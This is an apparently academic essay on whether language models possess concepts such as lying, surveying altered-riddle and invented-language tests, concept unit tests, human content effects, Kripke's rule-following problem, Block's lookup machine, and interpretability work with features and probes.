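A model that answers an altered riddle by saying the horse's name is Sunday may still have the concept of Monday, but it failed to use the concept where the question called for it. A tester could look for the same failure with the concept of lying by changing a famous story so that the boy who cried wolf really mistakes a large dog for a wolf each time. A model that still calls him a liar is probably responding to the original story. Each test would need a new change, since later models may have trained on the old one, and the altered riddles are now online too.

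### Instructions that go against familiar wording

In the riddle study, most models followed the form of a question after its meaning had changed. Zimmerman and colleagues tested whether models can follow the meaning of an instruction when familiar word sequences point to a different output. They were challenging a strong version of the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper. This version holds that a model's behaviour depends only on superficial regularities, such as which words and letters tend to occur together.

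Researchers described rules for invented languages in plain English, without any examples of correct output. They then ran each rule 50 times with GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, using Qwen3 both with and without its reasoning mode. The models date from 2024 or 2025.

The first test used pairs of letters that rarely occur together in English. The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story of about 20 sentences. The second listed the rare pairs but still asked for an English story. The third listed the same pairs, described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely echo what they have just read, the second and third prompts should produce similar shares of rare pairs. For GPT-4o, the median share was 0% with the first prompt, 0.2% with the second and 57% with the third. OLMo and the reasoning version of Qwen rose similarly,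 to 71% and 63%. Llama, which hadn't had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, showed no reliable difference between the second and third prompts.

This rules out echoing as the whole explanation for most of the models. It is weaker evidence that the models wrote in a language, because the score only counts letter pairs, and a page of random rare pairs would score very well. Zimmerman and colleagues also acknowledge that the prompts differed in more than the role they gave to the pairs.

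In the second test, a model had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". One prompt required only that the added verb be irrelevant, while another also required it to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. Neighbouring verbs in English are usually related, so this requirement goes against a strong habit. Every model's verb pairs were less alike in meaning with the second prompt, although the models marked fewer verbs correctly.

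The third test is the most convincing because it had an answer key. Models had to translate between two invented systems. The ending "-qw", for example, marked the past tense in one system and the future in the other, so a model that copied it would change the tense. The harder of two such tasks combined about 17 rules and used mainly numbers and punctuation, so the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a measure of overlap with the answer key, where 1 is an exact match, Qwen with reasoning had a median of 0.65, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen sometimes produced the exact answer.

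Familiar letter sequences probably couldn't produce an exact translation into a newly invented system. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in passages on unrelated subjects. The companies behind GPT-4o and Qwen haven't published their training text, so the search can't rule out contamination for those models. Their training text probably included other ciphers and invented languages, but training on those would give the models a general method, not the answers.

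The results refute the strong parrot claim for at least the best of these models. Zimmerman and colleagues set out to prove that models can sometimes follow meaning when it conflicts with familiar wording. They don't claim to have shown human-like understanding or reasoning, and how often models follow meaning in this way remains open. The tests also provide little evidence about concepts that a model brings to a session, because each prompt contained the entire rule. In this respect, an invented ending is like "crumb", Dora and Sam's private word for a lie about food.

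A model could pass these tests and still fail the altered riddles. The invented-language prompts included an instruction to abandon its usual habits, but the altered riddles included no warning that the usual answer was wrong. A tester can check whether this difference matters for lying by running the honest mistake with and without a sentence such as "Read carefully, because the obvious answer may be wrong." If the model gets the story right only after the warning, it can probably distinguish a mistake from a lie but doesn't always do so unprompted. The tester also needs to add the warning to the ordinary lies, since a model might respond to it by reversing every answer. A warning to consider what Dora believed would help too much, because it reveals half of the definition.

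### Unit tests for concepts

An earlier experiment controlled the cue during training. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Lovering and Pavlick turned several conditions for being a concept, taken from Fodor's 1998 book, into four tests. They modeled these on unit tests in software engineering, which are small checks that one part of a program works. They ran the tests on five image models, so the results aren't evidence about language models. The images belonged to 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two outlines.

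| Test | What a model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Give the label that fits the layout, shape and outline, whatever else changes | About 98% correct |
| Token of type | Represent "vertical" in the same way for ovals and rectangles, so that one detector finds it in both | Mostly passed, at around 75% in the harder version |
| Modular | Keep "oval" intact when the researchers remove "vertical" from its internal state | Largely passed |
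| Causal | Stop distinguishing classes that differ only in shape once the researchers remove shape | All five models failed |

Only the grounding test uses just the models' answers. Failure on the causal test is hard to interpret because the models may have used another internal record of the shape, or the removal may have been incomplete.

Lovering and Pavlick made the grounding test harder by adding misleading colours. During training, 99% of the daxes might be red, and the models then had to label daxes in other colours. Models with earlier training on other images were right 75% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. Even when colour had matched the class perfectly in training, they labelled by shape around half the time. Nothing in those examples favoured shape over colour, so the tendency to use shape probably came from the earlier training.

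The colours caused many errors, but Lovering and Pavlick explain why this doesn't show that the models lacked the concepts. A program that represents "dax" as an explicit symbol could also learn that daxes are nearly always red and let that influence a close decision. So a model can have the concept and still show a cue effect above 0, especially if the cue has been reliable in the past.

They make a similar allowance for perception, since someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk in poor light still has the concept of a cat. When 150 people tried the task, the most common label was correct only 63% of the time, largely because people had trouble telling a clean outline from a fuzzy one.

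Testers usually can't choose a language model's training text, but they can put labelled examples in its context. Suppose that in ten examples, every liar blushes and no honest speaker does. The tester then asks about a calm liar and a blushing honest person, and asks the same questions in fresh sessions without the examples. If the model answers correctly without the examples but incorrectly with them, it has picked up blushing as a new cue within the session and relied on it over the concept.

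### People respond to content too

People coped well with the altered questions in the riddle study, but they don't always separate a problem from its wording. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue that critics hold models to a standard that people fail. They wrote 433 short scenarios about everyday events and asked people and models to fill a gap in each with one of two options. The 142 people averaged 71% correct, when guessing would give 50%.

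In one set of scenarios, an item is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and people have to say whether the item gets warmer or colder. 79% correctly chose "colder" when the item was coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. The paper also describes earlier work by Lupyan, in which people who could state the rule for even numbers often mistook 798 for odd, and many who judged it correctly still said it was less even than 400. Hardly anyone would conclude that these people lacked the concept of an even number.

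Not all the errors came from carelessness. When Studdiford and Lupyan repeated questions with a second group, a wrong first answer multiplied the odds of a wrong second answer by about 3.8. Some people wrote justifications for their wrong answers. The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another. Even without this follow-up, carelessness couldn't explain the result for stew, because careless people would have been right about half the time.

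Across 46 models, many of the errors resembled people's. Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model that got 61% right, matched people most closely, with a correlation of 0.89 across question types. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87% right, better than people did, and their answers were less like people's.

The argument against the critics has three steps:

1. If changing irrelevant content is enough to show that a thinker lacks a concept whenever its answers change too, then many people lack ordinary concepts such as "colder" and "even".
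2. People do have these concepts.
3. So a change of this kind isn't enough to show that a model lacks one.

The argument is sound if people's answers do change with irrelevant content, but the stew example doesn't clearly show this. A reader who hears that Ali turns on the stove may assume that this matters to the story and that Ali is about to heat the stew. The same assumption is less natural for coffee, which people seldom heat on a stove. If this explanation is right, most people understood "colder" but imagined a different scene. The explanation would also apply to a model that said the stew gets warmer, so a tester should find out how people understand a story before counting a model's answer as a failure.

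The conclusion doesn't excuse every cue effect, because the size matters. Suppose people have a cue effect of 0.15 on the four cake stories, perhaps because some doubt that a nod can be a lie. The model with a cue effect of 0.23 is then close to the human result, while the one that looks for false sentences, at 1, is far outside the human range. In the riddle study, people and models made different kinds of errors, so ordinary human sensitivity to content can't account for the models' errors.

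People and models can also make similar errors for different reasons. A model may expect stew to get warmer because it learned from text by people who expect this, whatever leads those people to expect it. Studdiford and Lupyan disabled parts of several models to study the cause, but that evidence comes from inside the models, not from their answers.

A critic who wants to use wording effects as evidence that a model lacks a concept needs a fair human comparison. Each person should judge only one version of a pair, since seeing both would reveal what had changed. The group should include people who know the material as well as the model does. People and models should also have a similar opportunity to reflect. It would be unfair to compare hurried volunteers with a model that reasons at length, or a model that must answer at once with people who can take as long as they like. The tester should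 then compare the changes within pairs. The overall averages in the riddle study, about 66% for people and 68% for models, don't show those changes.

It also helps to ask both groups to reconsider, because people can step back and see that they have made a mistake, as Studdiford and Lupyan note. After a wrong verdict on Dora, a tester could ask in the same session what she believed when she spoke, and then ask for the verdict again. A respondent who says that Dora believed she was telling the truth and withdraws the accusation had the means to judge the case. One who gives that answer but still calls her a liar seems to have a different concept.

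### Fractured understanding

A model with a concept effect of 0.73 is hard to classify as simply having or lacking the concept. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) describes understanding as a matter of degree. A system understands a property of a thing if it contains an adequate internal model of the thing, has a stable way of connecting that model to the thing, and can use the model to predict reliably. The internal model has to capture real regularities, so a system that has only memorised its examples understands nothing in this sense.

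One of Freeborn's experiments shows the difference between memorising and having a rule. A small network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 110 + 5 = 115, which leaves 2. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 60% of them. It soon got nearly all of those right but failed on the pairs it hadn't seen. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly perfect. Memorised answers would not have helped with those pairs, so the network must have acquired something like a general rule.

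Most systems are somewhere between these two stages. In another of Freeborn's examples, a network learns the path of Mars across the sky from Tycho Brahe's records. Its curve passes close to the recorded positions and fills the gaps between them, including the loops where Mars appears to move backwards. This captures some real regularities, but the network can't give the shape of the planet's orbit. A second version, built to assume an elliptical orbit, estimated the orbit's eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle) at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093.

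Freeborn's *fractured understanding hypothesis* is that deep learning systems often understand, but in pieces that are reliable locally and only weakly connected. This would explain why the same system can seem very clever on one problem and hopeless on a similar one. Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment because one would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether that gives them an understanding of the world. Applying the hypothesis to a language model's concept of lying, for example, therefore extends it beyond what Freeborn proposed.

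On this extension, a model might possess the concept in some domains and not in others. Suppose its concept effect is 0.95 for stories about families, 0.90 for stories about schools and 0.30 for stories about used cars. Its average is about 0.72, the same as that of a model that scores 0.72 in all three domains and is moderately unreliable everywhere. But the first model handles lies well in stories about families and schools, and when a car dealer says something false, its answer usually doesn't depend on what the dealer believed. This weakness should recur across sessions, so the tester can map it with new stories.

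Philosophers would describe the first model in different ways. It doesn't meet Peacocke's condition, which applies to every topic. Bealer would probably say it has the concept of a lie only in the weak sense, because its understanding has gaps. Someone who allows for partial possession can say it has the concept when the topic is families or schools.

The hypothesis can fit any mixture of passes and failures once the results are in, so testing it requires predicting where the model will fail. If the model seems to have trouble with used cars in a first set of stories, it should also do badly on new stories about used cars and well on new stories about families. If the errors fall on different topics each time, they are more likely due to noise or badly written stories.

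The tester also has to make sure that the failure concerns lying and not cars. Suppose a dealer says that a car has never been in an accident, not knowing that the previous owner hid a crash from him. The tester asks in one fresh session whether the dealer lied, and in another whether he knew about the crash. If the model answers that he knew, it has misread the story. If it answers that he didn't know but still calls him a liar, it has understood the facts but failed to apply the concept to them.

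## Whether behaviour alone can settle the question

Suppose a model passes all of these tests across thousands of fresh sessions. It distinguishes lies from honest mistakes, recognises deceptive nods and gives the same verdicts in every format and on every topic. Two philosophical arguments from the early 1980s imply that even this wouldn't prove that it has the concept of a lie. Saul Kripke argued that the same answers would fit other rules too. Ned Block argued that a machine could give all the right answers without understanding any of them.

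### Answers that fit more than one rule

Kripke's main example is addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* describes a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

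x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits addition. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but he asks which fact about her makes it true that she meant addition. Verheggen notes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the problem applies to every expression in a language, not just to arithmetic.

One can invent a similar rule for lying. Suppose none of the tester's stories is longer than 500 words. Let a "quie" be a lie in a story of up to 500 words, and any false statement in a longer one. A model that follows the rule for "quie" will pass the whole test. The tester can add some stories of 600 words, but a rule that changes at 1,000 words will fit those answers too. Kripke gives a similar example, "skaddition", which matches addition for all the numbers a person could handle in her lifetime and gives 5 for the rest.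 For a language model, the limit would be the longest text it can read, which no test can exceed.

As an argument against behavioural tests, this becomes:

1. A behavioural test produces a finite number of answers.
2. Any finite set of answers fits at least two rules that disagree about some further case.
3. If the answers fit two rules equally well, they don't establish which rule the model follows.
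4. So no behavioural test can establish that a model follows the rule for "lie".

The third premise is the weakest. Infinitely many curves fit any finite set of measurements, but scientists still have good reasons to prefer a simple one. Nothing in ordinary training text would teach a model to change its idea of lying at the 501st word, so "quie" is a poor explanation of its answers.

However, a rule that looks bizarre to people may be a natural one for a model to learn. We don't worry that a child will learn quus, because children tend to continue a series the way their teachers do. We have less reason to expect this of language models, so a keystone written for people may not work for them. A tester can dismiss "quie" but should take seriously any odd rule that training could plausibly have produced.

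Kripke's sceptic would also object to the appeal to simplicity. Simplicity may be a reason to believe one of two hypotheses over the other, but he doubts that there is any fact for either hypothesis to describe. He considers about ten candidates for such a fact, including past behaviour, mental images and instructions. Suppose the person says that she adds by counting two heaps of marbles together. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which differs from counting for large heaps. Any further instruction she gives to explain "count" will raise the same question.

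*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) uses Kripke's argument against language models and concludes that a model based only on finite past uses can't capture what an expression means. But children also learn "plus" and "lie" from a finite number of uses. If the argument shows that no model has the concept of a lie, it seems to show that no person does either. To use it against models in particular, a critic has to name something that fixes the rule for using a word in people and is missing in models.

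Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is that we may say a person means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. A tester who compares a model's verdicts with people's verdicts on the same stories does much the same thing. Fenoglio accepts that no fact about an isolated system determines how it should go on, but would reject this use of Kripke's solution. On Fenoglio's view, a model that can't answer for its mistakes doesn't belong to the community whose agreement matters.

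### What the model would say

A common reply to Kripke is that meaning depends on what a person *would* say as well as on what she has said. On this view, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers, including numbers one has never encountered. Similarly, a model has the concept of a lie if it would say "yes" to stories that contain a lie and "no" to the others, whether or not anybody ever writes them.

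This reply is unusually precise for a language model. Once the tester has chosen a temperature, the weights fix a probability for every answer to every text the model can read:

P(answer | text, weights, temperature)

The tester can find out what a model would say about a new story by running the model on it. Kripke objected that nobody knows what a person would say about enormous numbers if her brain were large enough to hold them, since the change might drive her mad. That problem doesn't arise for stories short enough for the model to read, because its weights determine whether its verdicts change at 501 words. The model has no dispositions about longer stories, so a "quie" rule that changes only there still fits everything the model would say.

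The more serious objection is that people's dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. Most of us would say she means addition and keeps making a mistake. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means some other function, and all her answers are correct. As Jackman explains, the question is whether a speaker *should* have answered 125 to 68 + 57, which is different from whether she would have.

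The earlier story of the two boxes raises the same difficulty, because the model called Dora's mistake a lie in some sessions. The weights fix how often this happens with each wording, but we can't tell from that whether the model has the concept of a lie and sometimes slips, or is correctly using a looser concept that covers some honest mistakes.

A defender of the reply could count only the answers a model gives in good conditions. Kripke's sceptic will ask what makes conditions good, and it would be circular to answer "conditions in which the model follows the rule for 'lie'". A tester can avoid the circularity by specifying plain wording, time to reason and the most common answer from a hundred sessions. This would remove many slips. But a model that is always wrong about used-car dealers may still be wrong in good conditions, and this method would count its mistake as part of its concept.

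The verdict on the dealer is still wrong by English speakers' standard, but it is unclear whether the model has our concept and misapplies it or has a slightly different concept and applies it well. We can ignore this question if we only want to know whether to trust the model's verdicts, but not if we want to know which concept it has. Philosophers still disagree about whether dispositions can provide the answer.

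The missing memory makes little difference here. Kripke's sceptic assumes that a person remembers all her past sums perfectly, and argues that those sums still don't determine what she meant. A complete record of a model's earlier sessions wouldn't determine what it meant either. A person might also mean addition one year and quus the next. A model is simpler in this respect, because its weights are the same in every session, so its dispositions towards any given text can't change, even if it remains unclear which rule they express.

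### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against the idea that being intelligent just means being able to respond sensibly to whatever anybody says. He imagined a large team of programmers who write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep those remarks consistent, they might write them as Block's Aunt Bertha would. A simple machine stores the whole list. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

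The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". His argument has four steps:

1. If the ability to respond sensibly were enough for intelligence, anything with this ability would be intelligent.
2. A machine that only looks up stored conversations could have this ability.
3. That machine wouldn't be intelligent.
4. So the ability isn't enough, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

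The argument also applies to concepts. A table that paired every possible short story with the right verdict on whether someone lied would pass any test made of such stories, in every format and every fresh session, but it is hard to believe that the table would have the concept of a lie.

Block supports the third step with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Jones appears to be a genius, but the grandmasters are really playing each other. When we learn this, we stop crediting Jones with the moves, and Block thinks the programmers likewise deserve the credit for the machine's remarks.

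Block allows that a machine built or taught by people could have an intelligence of its own if it had general methods for learning and solving problems, just as children have their own intelligence although their parents brought them up. He also doesn't require the machine to work as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like us but process information very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

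*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that his machine's linguistic behaviour, and not its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent. Even if this is right, that behaviour would help a tester only if it appeared during the test, and Block designed the machine so that every reply within the time limit would be sensible.

### How large the table would be

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block considers this himself, using an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

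(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe.

The lack of memory between sessions means the table can be much smaller. In one long conversation, a sensible reply may depend on everything said before, so the table needs an entry for every sequence of sentences. If the tester asks each one-sentence question in a fresh session, earlier questions don't matter, and about 10¹⁵ entries are enough for any number of sessions. The tester can offset this by using longer stories. On the same assumptions, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible six-sentence stories, more than the usual estimate of about 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe.

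Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. A tester, however, wants evidence. Smoke is good evidence of fire where smoke machines are unlikely, even though the possibility of such a machine shows that smoke and fire are different things. To explain a real model's success by lookup, a critic has to show that the model could plausibly contain the table.

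A more modest calculation shows how hard that would be. Suppose the tester writes a story template with 15 details, such as names, places, objects and what the speaker believed, and prepares 20 options for each. The template produces

20¹⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁹ stories

Storing one yes-or-no verdict for each story would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ bytes. A model with a trillion two-byte weights has 2 × 10¹² bytes, enough to store separate verdicts for at most one story in two million. If the tester draws 500 of these stories at random and the model gets nearly all of them right, it can't have done so by storing a verdict for each.

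Most of the 15 details, however, are irrelevant to whether somebody lied, and a model that ignores them needs to store very little. A short set of instructions that works for trillions of stories is a rule rather than a lookup table, though it may be the wrong rule, such as "say 'lie' if the story contains a false sentence". Block suggests a more practical machine that combines a smaller store of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". The objection that the table would be too large doesn't apply to such a machine, so the tester also needs stories in which the usual cues point to the wrong answer.

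Writing new stories after the model's training has ended is a further safeguard. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares a stored table to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't give 13 × 12. The training text can't have contained a story written later, so if the model judges that story correctly, this is evidence against the claim that it stored its answers. The test can't rule out Block's imagined machine, because its programmers have already included every conversation that anyone could have in the time allowed, and no story is new to it. The new stories must also differ from old ones in more than their names, or a stored answer to a similar story might be enough to produce the right verdict.

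### From stored answers to shared structure

Block's argument suggests looking at how a model produces its answers. He doesn't say what kind of processing intelligence requires, only that his machine's processing isn't rich enough. Researchers who study a model's internal processing therefore need some idea of what to look for.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) proposes looking for a shared internal cause of a model's answers. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs in which ear shape and pupil shape always go together. Its answers will fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well. Budding follows the philosopher Martin Davies in distinguishing conformity to a rule from *tacit knowledge* of it, which requires an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and helps to cause the answers.

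Budding's main evidence is an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then said that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Changing one entry in a lookup table would leave the others unchanged, so the result suggests that the model's answers about the tower had a common source, although Budding describes the evidence as preliminary.

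Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for something similar in the case of concepts. As a model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers, which researchers call *activations*. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that responds to one thing in its many forms. The model of this kind that they discuss most is Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model in which researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It passed three checks:

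- it responded strongly to the bridge, whether the bridge appeared by name, by description, in another language or in a picture;
- it responded at full strength to nothing else;
- when researchers turned it up, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge, and named the bridge when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

A feature for lying should pass similar checks. It should respond to lies about cakes and cars and to deceptive nods, but not to honest mistakes. Turning it down should make the model less likely to say that Dora lied. Beckmann and Queloz add that a model's weights store a feature even when the current text doesn't activate it.

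Researchers often find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts, but people dispute whether the model really uses the features it finds. Some features fail on new text, and others may be statistical accidents. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model may run several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, which makes its understanding very unlike a person's. A feature for lying might therefore account for only some of the model's verdicts.

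Networks like the one that learned to add numbers and take a remainder provide further evidence against the lookup explanation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reports that such a network discards what it memorised once it learns a general method. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the network's internal complexity falls just as it begins to get new problems right.

Internal evidence therefore answers Block well but Kripke only partly. If researchers traced a model's judgements about lying to a mechanism that did not depend on text length, they would have a strong reason to reject "quie" in favour of "lie". But they could examine the mechanism on only a finite number of texts, and Kripke's sceptic, who questions machines as well as people, would ask what makes its output correct rather than a malfunction.

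### What a probe can find

A common way to search for a concept inside a model is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that sees the model's activations but not the text. The usual version computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

where h is a list of activations, w is a list of numbers that the probe learns, and w·h multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. If p is above 0.5, the probe reports that the concept is present.

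In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on seven small open models from 2024. For each concept, they used GPT-4o to write thousands of pairs of examples with a similar sentence structure. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, which counts as ambition, while Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something, which doesn't. They labelled all the examples with another GPT-4o prompt, which they had checked against at least 360 human labels.

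In Llama-3-8B, probes for ambition were 91% accurate in a middle layer and 92% accurate in the last one. They still reached 80% and 88% with 80 learned numbers instead of 4,096. When the researchers shuffled the labels or scrambled the text during training, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. They conclude that the information comes from the model's activations and that the probes haven't just learned the concepts themselves.

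This is harder to interpret because another probe was right 87% of the time from little more than which words were present. The researchers trained it on the numbers that represent each word before the model has related the words to one another, averaged over the whole example. Words such as "aim" and "reach" may therefore have been enough. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, because it breaks the labels' link to a surface cue as well as their link to the concept.

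A second experiment produced results more favourable to the model. The researchers made 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept, with the concept present in only two of the sentences. The output of a probe on the activations for the latest word rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell again afterwards. A probe on the average of all the words so far did not show this pattern. Abdelwahab and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does more than register which words are present. They may be right, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because an average over the whole story dilutes every sentence in it. A better control would average the original word representations over the latest sentence only.

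Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain information about ambition, not that the model uses it. Abdelwahab and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the concepts they detect influence what the model writes. They also acknowledge that their training and test examples came from the same source, so accuracy may be lower on truly new text.

For the concept of lying, a tester could train a probe on ordinary lies and honest statements, then apply it to honest mistakes and deceptive nods. If the probe classified Dora's honest mistake about the boxes as a lie, it would probably be detecting falsehood rather than lying. If it classified both kinds of story correctly, the tester could change the activations that the probe depends on and ask the model for verdicts in all four formats. If the verdict changed in the direct question but not in the washing-up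 format, the model would seem to use a different process when there is a penalty, which would help to explain why a model's verdicts depend on the format.

### Which evidence should come first

Friedman and Duede think that internal methods are currently "too fragile" to establish what is in a model's mind. They write about beliefs, desires and intentions, but much of their case applies to concepts. They cite a probe that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, but that was trained on affirmative statements and failed on negative ones. Later probes did better, but Friedman and Duede object that a probe for truth might really be tracking what experts widely believe, since most statements in the data would get the same label either way. Similarly, a probe for lying could be tracking statements that a speaker would be ashamed of.

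This is Kripke's problem again, inside the model. Friedman and Duede's remedy is *severe testing*, which means using tests that a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. A test can be severe only against alternatives that it gives a chance to fail. For example, including honest mistakes in a test of lying makes it severe against the hypothesis that the model merely looks for false sentences. But if the test has only short stories, it isn't severe against "quie", which would pass it.

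Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, so a tester has to build up conclusions setting by setting. They don't want to abandon internal methods, but they argue that researchers learn from behaviour what a mechanism has to explain. They compare this to biologists studying flight, who would learn little from a single ostrich feather if they didn't already know that birds fly by flapping their wings.

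In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the published version of the 2024 paper, Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about internal evidence. They argue that language models meet key conditions for representation under several philosophical theories, including theories that tie representation to a system's function. This conflicts with Butlin's claim that a bare text predictor represents only words. But Goldstein and Levinstein also think that beliefs and desires require robust dispositions to act. Although models show some signs of these dispositions in games, they find the evidence inconclusive.

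In the same way, a model might contain a feature for lying and judge Dora correctly, but ignore the difference between a lie and a mistake when it has a job to do. A tester could give it the job of buying parts from a supplier who has given a false delivery date. In half of the fresh sessions, the supplier misread a calendar, and in the other half he knew the date was wrong but wanted the order. The tester then asks whether the model would rely on the supplier's unsupported word about something else he has a motive to misrepresent. If the model trusts the supplier equally in both cases, its concept of a lie has little influence on what it does, however well it answers direct questions about lying.
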